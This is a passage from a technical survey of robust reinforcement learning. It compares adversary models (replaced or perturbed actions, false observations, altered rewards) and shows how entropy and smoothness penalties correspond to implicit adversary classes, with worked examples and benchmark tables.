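The expected reward changes in the same way, to $(1-\alpha)r(s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\kappa(b|s)r(s,b)$. Tessler and colleagues conclude that their model is a special case of robust optimisation over kernels and rewards. In their formula, the adversary chooses the kernel and the reward separately, but both must come from the same $\kappa$, since a single action determines them.

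The adversary can choose $\kappa$ freely in each state, but it cannot react to the agent's action. In the earlier shop example, an agent facing an adversary of this kind did better by tossing a coin. Here it has no reason to. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected reward plus discounted future value when action $a$ takes effect. The worst-case value satisfies

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b q(s,b).$$

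The adversary's best choice does not depend on the agent's, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its action. Tessler and colleagues can therefore prove that a deterministic stationary policy is always optimal in this model.

The derivation also shows that even at $\alpha=1$, where the adversary has complete control, the next-state distribution is a mixture of those that the agent's own actions produce. The model therefore leaves out some failures. For example, if an arm can only turn left or right, no mixture of these actions leaves it stuck in place, as a broken joint would.

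Suppose a robot can lift a box for a reward of 10 or push it for a reward of 6. An action adversary, which replaces the robot's chosen action with probability $\alpha$, can do no worse than make it push. Lifting therefore guarantees $10-4\alpha$ and pushing guarantees 6, so the agent lifts for every $\alpha$ below 1, and the two actions tie at $\alpha=1$. But if the lifting joint breaks, lifting earns 0. An adversary that can make the lift fail with probability $\rho$ includes this case at $\rho=1$, and it leads the agent to push once $\rho$ exceeds 0.4.

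Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every kind of disturbance. They think its simplicity makes up for this, because the engineer has to supply only the number $\alpha$, and the model then defines the uncertainty set.

### An attacker that controls something else

The adversary may also act through another agent in the same environment. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who cannot tamper with an air traffic control radar but can fly a commercial drone that interferes with it. The attacker may have only partial control of the other agent, which then follows the attacker's policy with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and its normal policy otherwise.

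From the victim's point of view, this too is a change in the transition kernel. The attacker can cause only what the other agent's actions could have caused, so a hijacked drone can block a radar but cannot alter the weather. Unlike in the replacement model, the effect of the attacker's action may depend on what the victim does at the same moment. The victim may then need to randomise, for example when choosing whether to pass on the left or right of a drone that is trying to block it.

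Liu and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, the victim loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. They infer that the attacker needs a fairly large budget to do serious damage, but they note that the bound may be loose and that longer games favour the attacker. At a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound reaches 100 when $\epsilon$ is 0.005.

A simple argument gives a tighter bound. Until the attacker first takes control, the run is the same as it would have been without an attack. The victim can lose only the rewards from that moment on, which in expectation come to at most

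$$\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon)}.$$

The bound on the victim's loss is about 33 for $\epsilon=0.005$ and about 92 for $\epsilon=0.1$. The victim loses this much if it normally earns 1 at every step and the attacker's first action leads to a dead end. The same bound applies to replaced actions, with $\alpha$ in place of $\epsilon$. A patient agent can therefore lose nearly all of its return to an attacker who controls one action in ten.

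### Disturbances added to every action

In the second model of Tessler and colleagues, the adversary disturbs every action. If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $\bar a$, the system executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

The effect of altering the agent's actions has been compared to that of a robot being heavier or lighter than expected. The comparison is exact for a cart on a frictionless track, where a cart that is 10% heavier accelerates as if the motor's force were 1/11 weaker. The adversary has the same effect with $\alpha=1/11$ and $\bar a=0$. It may not be able to reproduce the effect of a heavy torso on a walking robot, because the robot's motors act only at its joints. An adversary that pushes on the body directly can produce a wider range of disturbances. *Neetyabhas* (2026) applies the same model of altered actions to public health, where some people ignore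 the government's lockdown rules.

In this model, the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action. An agent that always chooses 1 is guaranteed only $1-2\alpha$ for $\alpha$ up to 1/2, because the adversary pushes the other way. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, the adversary doesn't know which way to push, and the expected reward is at least $1-\alpha$. Randomising raises the guarantee from 0.8 to 0.9 at $\alpha=0.1$, and from 0 to 0.5 at $\alpha=0.5$.

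Tessler and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots under both models, then tested them with masses not used in training. On most robots, both kinds of agent did better than ordinary ones. On a pole-balancing task, however, the agent trained with replaced actions did worse, possibly because the adversary was too strong for it to learn the task. The robust agents often did better even without any disturbance. In those cases, ordinary training must have fallen short of the optimum for the undisturbed problem, so some of the improvement at other masses may simply reflect better training.

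Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add a disturbance $\delta$ to each action, with every component of $\delta$ at most $\epsilon$ in size. Instead of training a separate adversary, their method learns the worst-case value of each action from the equation

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a'+\delta)\Bigr].$$

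The method alternates between solving this equation for the current policy and improving the policy against the worst $\delta$. Nie and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy when the calculations are exact. For robots, they approximate $Q$ with a neural network and combine it with an ordinary value estimate, so the agent also performs well without disturbances. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the strongest of their attacks. For the models of Tessler and colleagues, it gives the better of the two scores.

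| Robot | Ordinary training | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

The new method has the highest score in every case, but it is clearly more resistant to attack only on Ant, where it keeps 46% of its return, compared with 13% for ordinary training. On HalfCheetah it keeps 27% and ordinary training keeps 30%, so its lead under attack comes from a higher return without an attack. That lead of 287 is also smaller than the uncertainty of more than 400 that Nie and colleagues report for each score. Because the attacks relied on learned value estimates and an approximate search for $\delta$, the true worst-case scores may be lower for all these agents.

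### False observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the standard model of an adversary that attacks what the agent sees. In state $s$, the adversary shows the agent a state $u$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent acts as if it were in $u$, but the system moves on from $s$. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies

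$$V(s)=\min_{u\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|u)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

This operator is a contraction, so evaluating a policy is no harder than in the rectangular kernel problem. Finding the best policy is much harder, and Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state, two-action example that there may not be one.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | Stay, reward 0 | Go to $S_2$, reward 1 |
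| $S_2$ | Stay, reward 1 | Go to $S_3$, reward 0 |
| $S_3$ | Stay, reward 1 | Go to $S_1$, reward 0 |

The discount factor is 0.99. Without an adversary, the agent should take action 2 in $S_1$ and action 1 elsewhere, which returns 100 from every state. If the adversary can show the agent any state in place of any other, several policies have the following guarantees.

| Policy | Start in $S_1$ | Start in $S_2$ | Start in $S_3$ |
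|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 on seeing $S_1$, otherwise action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Either action with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No stationary policy is best from every state. Such a policy would have to guarantee 100 from $S_2$, so it could never take action 2 there. Since the adversary can make $S_2$ look like any state, the policy would have to take action 1 whatever state it observed. But then it would never leave $S_1$ and would earn nothing there, while the last policy in the table guarantees 60.7. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves the same result for teams of agents.

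Linked uncertainty sets caused a similar problem, because the adversary had to use one parameter in several states. Here the agent's choices are linked instead, because the agent may be in $S_2$ or $S_3$ when it sees $S_1$, and it can't choose a different response for each.

This link need not hold when the agent has memory. An agent that knows it starts in $S_1$ can take action 2 once and action 1 from then on, ignoring everything it sees. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100, while a stationary policy can guarantee only about 61.

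Once the adversary's behaviour is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which it must infer the state from imperfect observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that such problems typically require history-dependent policies. A single false observation does less harm to an agent that can compare it with earlier observations.

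### When false observations are harmless

In the three-state example, the adversary can show the agent any observation, but most sensor errors are small. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which no permitted false observation changes the optimal action. An agent that follows the ordinary optimal policy therefore acts correctly whatever the adversary shows it, so a best policy exists and making the agent robust does not reduce its reward.

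*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) includes a theorem on how often this assumption holds. Suppose the optimal value of each action is continuous in the state almost everywhere. Then for almost every state with a single best action, no sufficiently small error changes that action. How small the error must be differs from state to state. For a fixed error size, the exceptions lie close to states where two actions tie or where the values jump. These exceptions may fill little of the state space but still matter a great deal if the agent spends its time there. For instance, a controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right may hover around the point where the best direction changes.

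Li and colleagues found a sharp conflict in practice between robustness and performance without attacks. On four simulated robots, agents trained against false observations had returns 32% to 72% lower than ordinary agents when nobody attacked, but higher returns under the worst of six attacks. On Ant, the ordinary agent's return fell from 5,381 to −3,107 under attack, while the robust agent's fell only from 1,709 to 1,648. Li and colleagues blame the training, which they show tends to get stuck at robust but mediocre policies. They may well be right, but part of the conflict may be unavoidable, because the attacks could use any error up to a fixed size, including errors that change the optimal action.

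The choice of permitted observations can also exclude the attack that motivated the work. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of a stop sign that someone has altered so that a self-driving car takes it for a speed limit sign. The adversary in the paper may show any observation within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. According to the paper, this should let the adversary change one speed limit sign into another but not into a stop sign, which would be too easy to detect. But distance is symmetric, so a limit that excludes this change also excludes turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign.

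The budget can also apply to a whole run instead of a single step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which proves lower bounds for trained policies, lets the adversary divide one total budget among the steps. The adversary can then concentrate its changes on the few steps where a false observation does the most harm.

A policy can guard against false observations by reacting less to small changes in what it sees or by avoiding places where a mistake would do serious harm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) illustrates the second approach with an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog the agent should take the wide one, and smoother steering alone would not make it switch.

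### Altered rewards

An adversary that attacks rewards may change the actual reward or only the reward the agent observes. If it can lower the actual reward at every step by up to a fixed budget $\beta$, every policy loses exactly $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in the worst case, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is 10. Because this loss is the same for all policies, the best policy is the same at every budget. The adversary can change which policy is best only if its budget varies between states or actions, or depends on the policy.

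False reports of the reward don't harm a finished policy that doesn't use them, so researchers usually treat these attacks as a threat during training, as Nakanishi and colleagues note. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0.8, and an attacker raises the second to 1.1 in the training data. The agent learns to prefer the worse action. Knowing only that each reward may be wrong by up to 0.3 doesn't help a defender, because subtracting 0.3 from both reported rewards leaves their order unchanged.

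Knowing the attacker's goal can help the defender. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers attackers that alter rewards to steer the agent towards a target policy. The defence considers every set of original rewards that the attacker could have changed into the observed ones, and looks for the policy that performs best in the worst of these cases.

### The cost of computing attacks and defences

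McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker facing a fixed stationary policy can efficiently compute the best attack at any of the four points, or at several together. The attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process whose state records what has happened so far in the current step. If rewards take finitely many values, the size of this process is polynomial in the size of the original, so standard planning methods solve it in polynomial time. The result extends to victims with memory, but the computation required then grows with the size of the victim's policy. For example, a policy table that lists an action for every sequence of ten observations, with ten possible observations each time, has ten billion entries.

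The cost of defence depends on whether the attacker can falsify observations. If it cannot, and the agent sees the true state, the two sides play a game in which they take turns and nothing is hidden. Take an attacker that may replace action $a$ with any action in a permitted set $B(s,a)$. With $h$ counting the steps of a finite run, the agent can work backwards from the end:

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\min_{b\in B(s,a)}\Bigl[r_h(s,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'|s,b)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Bigr].$$

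This takes polynomial time. The attacker, unlike those of Tessler and colleagues, sees the agent's action before replacing it, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. For runs of finite length, McMahan and colleagues also handle attackers with goals other than minimising the agent's return.

With false observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, and restricting both sides to Markov policies does not help. This is because even against one known attack, the agent has to solve a partially observable problem, which is already NP-hard for such policies. Kernel adversaries can also make the problem NP-hard, but there the difficulty comes from constraints that link the adversary's choices. The attackers studied by McMahan and colleagues face no such constraints, since they choose afresh at every step after seeing the state. Defending against them is hard because the agent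 cannot observe the true state.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate attack and defence on a grid of 100 cells, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal while avoiding lava. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The attacker can act only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the best policy has a return of 3. An attacker that moves the agent lowers this to 0, one that falsifies observations lowers it to −100, and one that replaces actions lowers it to −160. Moving the agent does the least damage, even though the attacker can put it anywhere in these regions, because the agent still sees where it is and walks straight out of the lava. The best defence keeps the full return of 3 by taking a path between the two regions, which is possible only because this map has such a path.

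Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, ask how wrong a sensor model can be before the return of a given finite-memory policy falls below a chosen threshold. They consider gradual failures, such as a camera losing its calibration. The adversary may change the probability of each observation by up to $\delta$. Increasing $\delta$ never raises the worst-case return, so the algorithm can find the largest safe $\delta$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

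The search takes polynomial time if the errors may depend on the full history, because the adversary only needs to know the current content of the policy's memory. The algorithm may take exponential time if the errors must stay constant. As with kernels, the more expressive adversary is easier to compute with. By the containment argument, any $\delta$ that is safe against this adversary is also safe against constant errors.

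### When robustness at one point covers another

A guarantee against attacks on one part of the system also covers attacks on another part if every attack there can be reproduced by attacking the first part. For example, replacing actions has the same effect on transitions as changing the kernel from $P$ to the $P'$ derived above. The two kernels differ by at most $\alpha$ in total variation distance, because only a share $\alpha$ of the probability can move. When rewards depend only on the state, a policy that is robust to every kernel within that distance of $P$ is therefore also robust to replaced actions. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also notes that these two sets of kernels are closely related.

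Liu and colleagues prove a more general version for attackers that control another agent. The victim's kernel never changes more than the other agent's policy does, whether we measure both changes by total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence or any other measure in the same family. The broken joint is a counterexample to the converse.

False observations can in turn act like replaced actions. Showing the agent $u$ instead of $s$ changes its action probabilities from $\pi(\cdot|s)$ to $\pi(\cdot|u)$. An adversary that replaces actions with probability $\alpha$ can produce the same change if

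$$\pi(a|u)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s)\qquad\text{for every action } a.$$

If a false observation changes the probabilities of two actions from 50% each to 60% and 40%, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.2. If the policy is deterministic and any false observation changes its action, $\alpha$ must be 1. This gives the adversary complete control, and a guarantee against such an adversary is rarely very useful.

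The condition is more useful for continuous controls. If an observation error of size $e$ changes the agent's action by at most $Le$, a guarantee against action disturbances of size $Le$ covers the observation error. With $L=5$, an agent that tolerates action disturbances of 0.1 also tolerates observation errors of 0.02. However, a neural network may have a very large $L$, so tiny observation errors can cause large changes in its actions.

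Without such a condition on the policy, we can infer little about robustness at one of these points from robustness at the other. We can see this by starting the three-state example in $S_2$ and comparing two policies that each return 100 without an attack.

| Policy | Any observation may be false | One action in ten replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Action 2 on seeing $S_1$, otherwise action 1 | 0 | 90 |
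| Always action 1 | 100 | 15.8 |

The first policy relies on its observations, so false ones ruin it. If the adversary replaces an action instead, the policy still observes the true resulting state and keeps earning rewards. The second policy ignores its observations, so false ones have no effect on it. But if replaced actions move the agent from $S_2$ through $S_3$ to $S_1$, the policy doesn't respond to the change of state, and the agent stays in $S_1$ forever, earning nothing.

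## Penalty terms that are equivalent to an adversary

Some training objectives have no adversary and instead penalise certain kinds of policy, which is called regularisation. For many such penalties, there is an adversary class over which every policy's worst-case return equals its penalised return, so maximising one also maximises the other. An engineer who adds one of these penalties has in effect chosen an adversary class, perhaps without knowing which.

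### Penalties for reward changes

Suppose the adversary may lower the reward of each action $a$ in state $s$ by an amount $\delta(a)$, as long as $\sqrt{\sum_a\delta(a)^2}\le\alpha$. The agent's expected loss in that state is $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\delta(a)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$, where $\|\pi_s\|=\sqrt{\sum_a\pi(a|s)^2}$. The adversary reaches this limit by making each fall proportional to the action's probability. Since rewards don't affect where the agent goes, we can subtract the loss in each state separately:

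$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,q(s,a)-\alpha\|\pi_s\|\Bigr].$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the nominal reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A norm of the policy replaces the minimum over reward functions. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved this equivalence for general reward sets, where the penalty is the largest expected loss that any member of the set can cause.

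The norm is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt{A}$ for one that takes all $A$ actions equally often, so the penalty favours randomising. Suppose an agent makes a single decision between action 1, which has a reward of 2, and action 2, which has a reward of 1. Up to a radius of 1, the best policy is to always take action 1. At a radius of 2, that policy guarantees an expected reward of 0, while taking action 1 with probability 0.69 guarantees 0.18.

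The form of the reward set determines the penalty. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) explains this for norm balls. In the table, $d$ is the discounted number of visits.

| Which rewards share a radius | Penalty on the return | How the agent can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\alpha_{s,a}$ | Avoid uncertain actions |
| All actions in a state | $\sum_s d(s)\,\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|$ | Randomise within states |
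| All actions in all states | $\alpha\|d\|$ | Spread its visits widely |

If all the radii in the first row are equal, the penalty is equivalent to the fixed reward budget from the previous section, which never changes the best policy. The set in the last row is linked, but its worst case is easy to compute for a given policy because the policy's visits don't depend on the rewards.

### Penalties for kernel changes

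When the adversary changes the transition kernel, the damage depends on how much the next states differ in value, so a penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel can't equal the worst-case loss. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove this in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. If every reward is zero, the return is zero under every kernel, so the penalty must be zero. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, it must then be zero for all other rewards too.

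The penalty of Derman, Geist and Mannor for kernels accordingly contains the value function. Let the adversary add errors to the transition probabilities out of state $s$, with a combined norm of at most $\beta$. The same inequality now gives a loss of at most $\gamma\beta\|\pi_s\|\|v\|$, so the equation becomes

$$v(s)=\max_\pi\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,q(s,a)-\bigl(\alpha+\gamma\beta\|v\|\bigr)\|\pi_s\|\Bigr].$$

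A twice regularised decision process is so called because it penalises both the policy and the values. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to agents that learn without a model. On a grid of 25 cells, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a method that solves a minimisation problem at every step, and both gave the same values. The gap is partly due to the slow comparison method, since Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithms for other rectangular sets take little more computation than ordinary planning.

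The ball includes errors that make the probabilities out of a state add up to more or less than 1, which no real kernel can do. As a result, the penalty is positive even when every state has a value of 100 and no real change to the kernel could affect the return. Adding the same constant to every reward also changes the penalty. Kumar and colleagues use a closed form for sa-rectangular balls that avoids these problems by requiring the errors to sum to zero. This form replaces $\|v\|$ with the smallest value of $\|v-\omega\|$ over all constants $\omega$, which measures how far the values are spread out.

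Because of these impossible kernels, the equation of Derman and colleagues is also guaranteed to be a contraction only if $\beta$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{S})$, where $S$ is the number of states. This limit would be unnecessary if all the kernels were valid. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 0.001.

### The reward changes behind an entropy bonus

We can also derive the adversary from a penalty. The most widely used penalty comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. This method adds the entropy $H(\pi_s)=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$, to each reward. Apart from a constant, this equals subtracting $\alpha$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference policy $\pi_0$ that chooses all actions with equal probability.

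Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, find the corresponding adversary by convex duality. A convex penalty $\Omega$ has a conjugate, $\Omega^*(\delta)=\max_\pi[\sum_a\pi(a)\delta(a)-\Omega(\pi)]$, and taking the conjugate again recovers the penalty:

$$\Omega(\pi)=\max_\delta\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a)\,\delta(a)-\Omega^*(\delta)\Bigr].$$

This describes an adversary that lowers the rewards by $\delta$ and pays a price of $\Omega^*(\delta)$ for doing so. For the divergence penalty, the price is $\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\delta(a)/\alpha}$. Adding a constant to every $\delta(a)$ raises the damage and the price equally, so the adversary loses nothing by picking a $\delta$ with a price of zero. We can therefore replace the price with a limit:

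$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\delta(a)/\alpha}\le 1.$$

For the same two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.73 and has a penalised return of 1.62. The worst reward change for this policy is $\delta(a)=\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$, which lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62. Both rewards are then 1.62, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. The table compares this policy with always taking action 1.

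| Rewards after the change | In the set? | Return of the 0.73 policy | Return of always taking action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (no change) | Yes | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 1.62 and 1.62 | Yes | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1.4 and 3 | Yes | 1.83 | 1.40 |
| 1.7 and 1 | No | 1.51 | 1.70 |
| 1.8 and 0.8 | No | 1.53 | 1.80 |
| Worst case over the set | | 1.62 | 1.31 |

The adversary can lower one reward only if it raises the other, and the reduction is always less than $\log 2$ (about 0.69). The penalty therefore protects against errors about which action is better, but the set excludes cases where one reward falls and the other does not rise.

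Raising the limit from 1 to $e^{\epsilon/\alpha}$ enlarges the set and lowers every policy's guarantee by exactly $\epsilon$, so it never changes which policy is best. Changing the temperature does, because it alters the shape of the set. Near a temperature of zero, the adversary may lower no reward by more than $\epsilon$. At very high temperatures, only the average fall has to stay below $\epsilon$, so one action's reward can fall a lot if changes to the other actions' rewards offset it. Ashlag and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a bonus on the entropy of the states that the agent visits.

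### What maximum-entropy training covers

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) gives the adversary a single budget for the whole run, which limits the total of $\log\sum_a e^{\delta(a)}$ over the states the policy is expected to visit. The set of allowed perturbations therefore depends on the policy, and the adversary can reserve its budget for the states the agent visits most often.

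Eysenbach and Levine's analysis uses plain entropy, with no reference policy. In the two-action example, the limit $\sum_a e^{\delta(a)}\le1$ forces both rewards to rise, so the set excludes the original rewards, and even the worst case has rewards of 2.31. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that such a policy is robust only to increases in reward, and they fix this by including a reference policy $\pi_0$. This also removes Eysenbach and Levine's puzzling result that a higher temperature can shrink the set.

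Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks, where maximum-entropy agents did better than standard ones under the worst-case reward $r-\log\pi$. But a maximum-entropy agent with a temperature of 1 is trained to maximise the expected total of this same reward, so the test mainly confirms that the training worked.

For changes in the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound, and the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward than the one it will earn. Consider runs of $T$ steps with positive rewards. The set contains every kernel $\tilde P$ for which

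$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde P(s'|s_t,a)}\Bigr]\le\epsilon,$$

where the expectation is under the nominal kernel $P$. For every kernel in the set, the return is at least

$$T\exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\tfrac1T\log r_t+H(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)+H(\pi_{s_t})\Bigr]-\epsilon\Bigr).$$

Eysenbach and Levine leave out the final $-\epsilon$, but the proof requires it, and Ashlag and colleagues include it in their similar bound for state entropy. The first entropy term rewards the agent for going where the transitions are random. Eysenbach and Levine calculate that $\epsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, and conclude that more random policies are robust to a larger set. But a larger $\epsilon$ also lowers the bound.

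The bound can be very weak. Suppose there are two states, and every action leads to one of them with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1. For the set to contain even the unchanged kernel, $\epsilon$ must be at least $T\log(2A)$. After 100 steps, the bound for any policy is then at most about $10^{-16}$ of the ordinary return.

The set can also exclude simple disturbances. In an example with normally distributed transitions, Eysenbach and Levine note that the adversary must increase the variance, because otherwise the left-hand side of the condition is infinite. A steady wind that shifts every next state by the same small amount leaves the variance unchanged, so it is not in the set.

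In practice, maximum-entropy agents are more robust than this theory can explain. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole, then searched for the worst position of the hole. Both standard and maximum-entropy agents coped with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded when the hole could move by 1.5 or 2 cm. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard agent always used the same one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that entropy combined with penalties for failure lets agents withstand stronger action noise than they met in training. But more entropy does not always help. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents with noisy observations on two chaotic systems. In one, robustness kept improving as the entropy bonus grew, but in the other it declined beyond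 a certain point.

An entropy bonus on actions tends to add randomness around a single main route, which a large obstacle can block. Ashlag and colleagues found that a bonus on the entropy of visited states helped agents get around such obstacles, because it rewards them for using several routes. The benefit was smaller when the agent had few trial runs to estimate how often it visited each state.

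### Smoothness penalties against false observations

A natural defence against false observations is to penalize how much the agent's action probabilities can change when its observation changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues introduced such a smoothness penalty along with their model of these attacks. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) relates this penalty to two other methods, Radial and WocaR-RL. Radial trains the agent as if an attacker had made its good actions as unlikely as possible and its bad ones as likely as possible. WocaR-RL favours actions whose value stays high under attack.

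Their first theorem bounds the loss of return, and not only the change in actions. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return without an attack and $J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})$ the return under the worst attack. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le\frac{2\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\bigr].$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack, averaged over the states it visits when there is no attack. Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL, each consisting of that method's own term plus the smoothness penalty. These bounds explain why adding the smoothness penalty to the other methods tends to help.

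The bound is informative only for exceptionally smooth policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, but the factor in front of the average is 20,000. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless the attack changes the action probabilities by less than 0.005 on average. For a deterministic policy, the distance is 1 in every state where the attack changes the action, however slightly.

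Most methods give the penalty a fixed weight $\lambda$, which the engineer finds by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead treat robustness as a constraint, for example that an attack may cost at most a share $\eta$ of the current return:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy before the update. Since the true loss is hard to compute, the method uses one of the upper bounds in its place. It raises $\lambda$ while the bound is above the limit and lowers $\lambda$ otherwise. A fixed penalty is the special case in which $\lambda$ never changes.

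If the policy satisfied the constraint exactly, its return under attack would have a proven minimum. The proof does not cover the working algorithm, which drops the terms for how much the policy changes in one update and replaces the largest possible reward with the largest one observed so far. Andam and colleagues bound the violation that the dropped terms can cause, but not the error from the estimates.

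They tested each agent on three simulated robots against 2,328 trained attackers. The table shows the lowest score across three families of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness, fixed weight | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Smoothness, constrained | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial and smoothness, fixed weight | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
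| Radial and smoothness, constrained | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL and smoothness, fixed weight | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| WocaR-RL and smoothness, constrained | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

Adding the smoothness penalty to Radial or WocaR-RL improved the score in all six cases, as the bounds suggest. Using the constraint instead of a fixed weight improved the score less consistently, in six of nine comparisons. One of those improvements was only 6 points, and many of the scores vary by more than 1,000 between episodes.

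The Hopper results also show that the constraint did not hold in practice. The best agent was trained with a tolerated loss of 20%, but its score fell by 43%, from 2,617 without an attack to 1,487 under the worst attack. The constraint applies to discounted returns and the scores are undiscounted, but the gap is still large.

### Whether the implied class is the right one

A serious objection to all these methods is that mathematical convenience determines the adversary class. Nobody chose the entropy set because they expected rewards to fall only when others rise. If the real danger is that the first reward in the two-action example drops from 2 to 1.7, the entropy bonus lowers the agent's earnings, since the maximum-entropy policy earns 1.51 while always taking action 1 would earn 1.7. Enlarging the set by an $\epsilon$ of 0.16 covers this drop, but it only lowers the policy's guarantee,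 to 1.46, and doesn't change the policy. Ashlag and colleagues also show that an entropy bonus can lower an agent's average return in its worst runs by an unlimited amount.

Defenders can reply that these methods require little computation and that the engineer can inspect the adversary class before training. Checking whether the entropy set contains a particular reward change takes one line of arithmetic. If the set doesn't contain it, the engineer can start from the changes they want to guard against and derive a penalty for them, as Derman and colleagues do.

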